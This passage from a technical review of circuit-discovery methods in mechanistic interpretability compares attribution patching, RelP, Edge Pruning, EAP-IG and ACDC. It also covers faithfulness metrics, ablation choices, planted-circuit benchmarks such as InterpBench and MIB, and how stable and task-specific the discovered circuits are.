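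*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining predictions. It treats some parts of the model as constants during the backward pass, including the attention weights and the scaling factor in each normalisation layer. For an MLP's activation function f, this amounts to using the ratio f(x)/x instead of the slope at x. For min(b, 1), the ratio at b = 3 is 1/3, so the estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which equals the true effect. They match only because the corrupted value is 0. With a corrupted value of 0.5, the estimate would be −0.83 and the true effect −0.5.

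RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching. On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and measured effects for MLP outputs was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP. This is the most striking case, but RelP's estimates also correlated better with the measured effects in the other seven models, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If patching changes an activation by δ, the error of the linear estimate is

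½ δᵀHδ + a remainder,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that activation. H depends on everything between the patched component and the output. Zhang and Wang found that this downstream network, rather than the curvature of the component itself, causes most of the error. The two kinds of curvature are almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), and a correction based on the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%. They compute Hδ with a second backward pass, without ever forming the whole matrix.

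The correction works well when δ is small enough for the expansion to hold. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it reduced the average error on the five most important components from 18% to 12% of the range of true effects. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 3%. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the single-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while using five steps reduced it from 22% to 18%. Errors on factual recall stayed high, at 49% in Llama-3.1-8B even with five steps. The single-step correction also doesn't improve the estimate for min(b, 1), because the second derivative at b = 3 is zero too.

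Zhang and Wang also report better circuit recovery. On GPT-2 IOI, the corrected scores recovered all of the top 20 heads, compared with 95% for attribution patching. On Greater-Than, the overlap in the top five heads rose from 70% to 83%. They measured recovery against the ranking from activation patching, not against a human-found circuit or with a test of faithfulness. The results therefore confirm that the estimate is more accurate, but Hanna and colleagues found that more accurate estimates don't always produce more faithful circuits.

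The compute the correction needs is a more serious problem. Attribution patching gets every score from one backward pass, while the correction needs separate passes for each head. Patching a head directly takes one forward pass, which takes less compute than a backward pass. By this count, the correction takes more compute than the exact measurement it approximates.

It therefore seems better to use the compute for exact measurements, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) do in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so their method patches a small representative sample, takes the median error, and adds it to all the estimates it has not checked. It uses the remaining compute to patch the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the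 same compute only on the largest estimates.

Errors also recur across prompts, so measurements on earlier prompts can be used to correct a component's average effect on later ones. This correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual completion but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, probably because the measured prompts were not representative. Even accurate estimates describe components one at a time, which according to the paper does not guarantee a faithful circuit when many are patched together.

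### Scoring edges together

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues addressed this in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) by choosing all the edges jointly. They give each edge a mask between 0 and 1, which mixes the edge's current value with its corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks at once to keep the KL divergence from the full model low while pushing most masks towards 0. Finally, they round each mask to 0 or 1. Subnetwork Probing, one of the older methods in the 2023 comparison, did something similar for nodes.

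Edge Pruning is closely related to EAP. When every mask is 1, the slope of a metric with respect to one mask is that edge's EAP score with the sign reversed. EAP computes this slope once, in the intact model, while Edge Pruning recomputes its gradients over 3,000 steps as the other masks change. In Edge Pruning, an edge can therefore gain importance when edges that could substitute for it are removed.

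Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, keeping about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

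Choosing randomly between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69, so both older methods do poorly here. EAP is still by far the fastest on small datasets, but more examples don't improve its circuit. Edge Pruning matched ACDC's faithfulness with 2.65 times fewer edges. The methods were closer on simpler tasks, such as IOI with a single template. The comparison doesn't include EAP-IG, so it doesn't separate the effect of choosing edges jointly from the effect of EAP's poor gradient estimates.

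Edge Pruning also works on much larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, it found a circuit for evaluating Boolean expressions. The circuit uses 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges and has an accuracy of 79%, compared with 82% for the full model. The run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

Different circuits can have similarly low divergence, though. Bhaskar and colleagues ran the method from 12 random starting points on each of three tasks. Within a task, the circuits were almost equally faithful, but two runs typically shared only about 40% to 70% of the edges that appeared in either.

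### Dispensing with corrupted prompts

All the methods so far depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond Patching*, 2026) avoid this dependence during the search by comparing paraphrases. They take 100 examples of a task, write five paraphrases of each, and compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, averaging over paraphrases to reduce the influence of wording. For the attention heads or the MLP in each layer, they use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. A head scores highly if it has a large share of these directions and the gradients in its layer are consistent across examples.

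This spectral method performed about as well as EAP and EAP-IG or better on twelve tasks. On IOI, its ten highest-ranked heads all belong to the 26-head circuit that human researchers found, as do EAP-IG's. In the main test, the researchers corrupted the top-ranked heads and measured how quickly performance fell. This shows that the model needs those heads, but not that they are enough to do the task. The method ranks heads and MLP weight matrices rather than edges, so it can't replace EAP where the connections matter. It still needs a task loss, often one that contrasts a right and a wrong answer.

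### Instability under resampling

The choice of clean prompts matters too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat an edge's importance as an average over all prompts that could represent a task, and researchers estimate this average from a sample. They drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original with replacement and reran the whole search on each. They also varied the paraphrasing, the corruption and how scores were combined, and compared EAP with two forms of EAP-IG and a method that averages clean and corrupted gradients.

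The resulting circuits differed substantially under nearly all of these changes. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, no method gave consistently more stable circuits than the others. They also patched every edge directly for IOI in GPT-2 small and found that the exact effect of the same edge differs widely between prompts. EAP and EAP-IG add noise of their own, but a better gradient estimate can't remove the variation already present in the exact effects.

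Using more prompts should help, since the standard error of an average over n independent prompts falls in proportion to 1/√n. But selecting a circuit also requires a cutoff score, and a small change in the averages can move edges with similar scores across it. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuit changes.

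## Tests that do not rely on human-found circuits

Measuring faithfulness doesn't require a human-found circuit, so researchers can do it even on a task that nobody has studied. Hanna and colleagues found that high overlap with a human-found circuit did not guarantee high faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90% of the human-found circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%, and the corresponding circuit for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of 51%.

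Node overlap weights all nodes equally and ignores edges, so a circuit can score highly while lacking a connection that the rest depends on. This seems to have happened on the subject-verb agreement task. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlaps more with the activation-patching circuit than EAP-IG's does, but it is much less faithful, probably because it lacks the edge from the input to MLP 0.

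Overlap can still be informative. Hanna and colleagues took a faithful circuit for each of nine tasks and ran it on the other eight. Node overlap between two tasks' circuits (shared nodes divided by the nodes in either circuit) correlated at 0.86 with faithfulness on the other task. Much of this correlation probably comes from the extremes, since most pairs of unrelated tasks have low overlap and near-zero faithfulness, while the variants of Greater-Than are high on both.

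Moderate node overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to how faithful each is on the other's task. The circuits for Hypernymy and Capital-Country have a node overlap of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital-Country, but the Capital-Country circuit has only 0.2 on Hypernymy. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both numbers. Hanna and colleagues also tried a one-way measure, the share of one circuit's nodes that the other contains. It reflected the larger size of the Hypernymy circuit but overestimated the similarity of other pairs.

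### How the ablation changes the score

Faithfulness has its own problem, which is that the score depends on how one ablates the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
- which replacement value to use
- whether to treat all token positions alike or only keep the circuit at specific ones
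- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The researchers who found the IOI circuit reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They ablated nodes, replaced the ablated activations with mean values, and kept the circuit only at specific token positions. Miller and colleagues changed these settings one at a time and in combination. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the median score to well over 100%, even though ablating edges at specific positions most closely matches the circuit as first described. Using values resampled from corrupted prompts instead of means lowered the score, significantly so for nodes. Treating all token positions alike also lowered the score, and some combinations of settings scored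 below 0%.

The result also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. The original 87% is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's. Computing the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher number. The percentages vary widely between prompts. The middle half can span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference on those prompts is close to zero.

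On Docstring, the edge-level circuit did much better with means than with resampled values. Geng and colleagues measured 34% for this circuit using resampled values. Restricting the circuit to specific positions gave low scores on Docstring but raised scores on IOI. In a third circuit, which recalls the sports that athletes play, resampling reduced accuracy to 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three sports. The corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the ablation supplied evidence for a wrong answer.

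Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to compute that as well as which name it should be. Replacing them with their mean over similar prompts preserves this information, so the circuit only has to compute which name.

The choice of ablation affects the 2023 comparison. ACDC ablates edges with corrupted values at all positions, and of the three reference circuits, only the one for Greater-Than came from nearly the same procedure. The other two came from tests of whole nodes. An algorithm can therefore score lower for omitting an edge that matters only under the ablation used to find the reference circuit.

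### Circuits known by construction

Such a mismatch is easiest to see when the true circuit is known. Tracr compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which components carry out the program. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr models, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". With the task loss and corrupted activations, ACDC had AUCs of 0.679 and 0.200. With zero ablation, it scored 1.000 on both.

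Miller and colleagues traced the difference to the answer key. In the proportion model, one edge carries only token positions from the input to an attention head. These positions are the same in clean and corrupted prompts, so patching the edge changes nothing and ACDC correctly removes it. Zeroing the edge, however, removes the positions and breaks the model. Conmy and colleagues had included the edge in the key for both kinds of ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a key that was correct for patching with corrupted activations, ACDC and edge-level versions of Subnetwork Probing and HISP all recovered both circuits perfectly.

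However, Tracr models are poor stand-ins for language models because most of their weights are zero and they never store several features in the same dimensions, whereas trained networks appear to do so. *InterpBench* addresses this by training ordinary transformers to contain a given circuit. Gupta and colleagues match each node of a known program to a component of the transformer. They replace the node's value with its value on another input, make the same swap in the transformer, and train the transformer to give the same output as the program. They also swap the values of components outside the circuit and penalise any change in the output. The collection has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit.

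In tests on 16 of these models, ACDC clearly beat node-level Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which the ACDC paper had left uncertain. Plain EAP did poorly, consistent with ACDC's large advantage described earlier, but Gupta and colleagues call EAP-IG a strong contender against ACDC. EAP therefore seems to do poorly on these models because it takes the gradient at a single point, not because it uses gradients.

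The main objection is that planted circuits may be unlike learned ones. Geng and colleagues note that models with planted circuits lack the full complexity of mechanisms learned in pretraining. The training procedure also penalises every effect from outside the circuit, which discourages the kind of backup heads that GPT-2 small has. Gupta and colleagues checked that their models resemble "natural" ones more closely than Tracr's do, but the natural models were small transformers trained on the same toy tasks.

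Planting a circuit also doesn't fully determine which edges belong to it, because the training swaps whole nodes. When Geng and colleagues converted the planted circuits into edges, they found that the benchmark's edge list sometimes left out connections that the node-level circuit uses. For one model, they had to expand the list from 30 edges to 587 to reproduce its behaviour.

### A shared benchmark

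*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that scores methods mainly by faithfulness, on fixed prompts and at many circuit sizes. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Final scores come from a private test set, which for IOI contains names that don't appear in the public data.

Let f(C_k) be the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a proportion k of the model's edges. The benchmark has two main metrics:

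CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, both from k = 0 to 1.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) increases with performance, while the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) increases with any departure from the full model, so a lower CMD is better. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size and another's have exactly 1. The first method has the better CPR (1.2 to 1), but the second has the better CMD (0 to 0.2). Using both metrics separates finding the components that help with a task from finding everything that affects it, two goals that earlier papers often mixed.

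Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and estimate the area from those. Circuits that keep more than a tenth of the edges account for 90% of that range, so circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges, which Hanna and colleagues were looking for, barely affect the score. A method could therefore rank highly on MIB without being good at finding small circuits.

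Attribution methods and methods that learn a mask, such as Edge Pruning, did best. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, EAP-IG has the highest average score, but other attribution methods are still competitive. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark. The benefit of filtering fits the instability that Méloux and colleagues found when they resampled prompts.

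### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

MIB assumes that a more faithful circuit is a better one. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested this assumption on pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model, always with resampled values outside the circuit. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the lower divergence matches the full model's answer less often.

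They ran four methods 30 times per task, cutting each circuit to the size of the human-found one. This also gives a new comparison of EAP and ACDC without relying on shared edges. The table shows average agreement with the full model or, for Greater-Than, the share of valid years. Edge-SP is Subnetwork Probing applied to edges. In the Acronym task, the model predicts the letters of an acronym.

| Task | Human-found circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
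|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.0% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Greater-Than | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Docstring | 34.0% | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Acronym | 87.7% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% |

ACDC beats EAP on all four tasks, including the two where EAP had the higher AUC in 2023. EAP-IG beats ACDC on IOI and Greater-Than. EAP-IG also had the highest agreement on all ten InterpBench models, at 99.7% or more. EAP scored nearly as high on most of them but fell to 59% on one and 26% on another.

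Misranking was common among these circuits. On the four tasks in the table, the divergence with resampled values ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. Across the four methods, the misranking rate was 18.0% with resampled values, 27.6% with means and 41.2% with zeros.

The figures for resampled values are less worrying than they look, because choosing the wrong circuit lost only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. With 100 test prompts, a single prompt can account for a full point, so sampling error probably explains many of these cases. The two measures also differ by design, since the divergence is affected by changes in probability that leave the top answer the same.

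The zero-ablation results are harder to dismiss. Geng and colleagues also made pairs of circuits without a discovery algorithm, by swapping edges in and out of the human-found circuits. On Greater-Than, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of these pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. But the agreement measure always uses resampled values, so this partly shows again that circuits rank differently under different ablations.

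Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the altered inputs a circuit receives when everything around it is ablated. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. However, they tried up to 50 restorations per pair and counted a reversal if any one of them worked on both sets of prompts. The restored signals may also give a circuit information it couldn't compute itself. The experiment is good evidence that rankings are sensitive to the surrounding signals, but it doesn't provide a better score.

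### Different circuits for the same task

Tests of overlap also assume that there is one right circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues examined this assumption with a copying task, in which a model sees a random sequence of words, then some distractors, then the start of the sequence again, and must continue the sequence. They drew the words from four bands, based on how often they appear in the training data, plus a mixture, and ran ACDC on three fresh samples of each.

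In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band had an average edge overlap of 0.385, barely more than the 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Yet circuits worked about as well on another sample from their band as on the one used to find them, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. Edges found in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. ACDC apparently keeps one of several interchangeable routes, as in the earlier example of min(a + b, 1), and small differences in the data determine which one.

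The same tests can detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and found circuits that differed in both structure and function. If models often contain interchangeable routes, low overlap with a reference circuit is weak evidence against a method, since any of these ACDC circuits would look mostly wrong when judged against another.

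This study also found a much larger gap between ACDC and EAP-IG than the others did, with ACDC ahead. At the same circuit size, EAP-IG recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy in the larger models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to recover half of the full model's accuracy. Part of the gap may come from the disconnected circuits that top-k selection can produce, as Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, and part may come from EAP-IG's scores.

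Many studies avoid this difficulty by keeping every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit. This makes circuits look much better than they are. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by 85 percentage points for the edges that all five conditions shared in Pythia-1.4B.

### Circuits that serve every task

A circuit can also pass a test on its own task because it contains parts that the model needs for almost anything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) checks for this on six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to select the top 10% of heads and MLPs for each of 1,000 examples per task, and defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples.

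These circuits were consistent. In the median case, 88.6% of an example's components belonged to the task's circuit. But they were hardly specific to their tasks, since zeroing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing other tasks' circuits. Circuits made of individual neurons were much less consistent, with a median of 3.9%, but more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points. RelP gave similar results, though its component circuits were somewhat more specific, with a gap of 5.4 points.

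The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Removing whole MLPs unsurprisingly harms every task, but the conclusions held when Li and Subramani used mean values instead of zeros.

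Circuits made of edges may be more task-specific than circuits made of nodes, since two tasks can use the same MLP through different connections. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the edge overlap between circuits for different tasks was often 0.05 to 0.15, and that most circuits had near-zero faithfulness on unrelated tasks.
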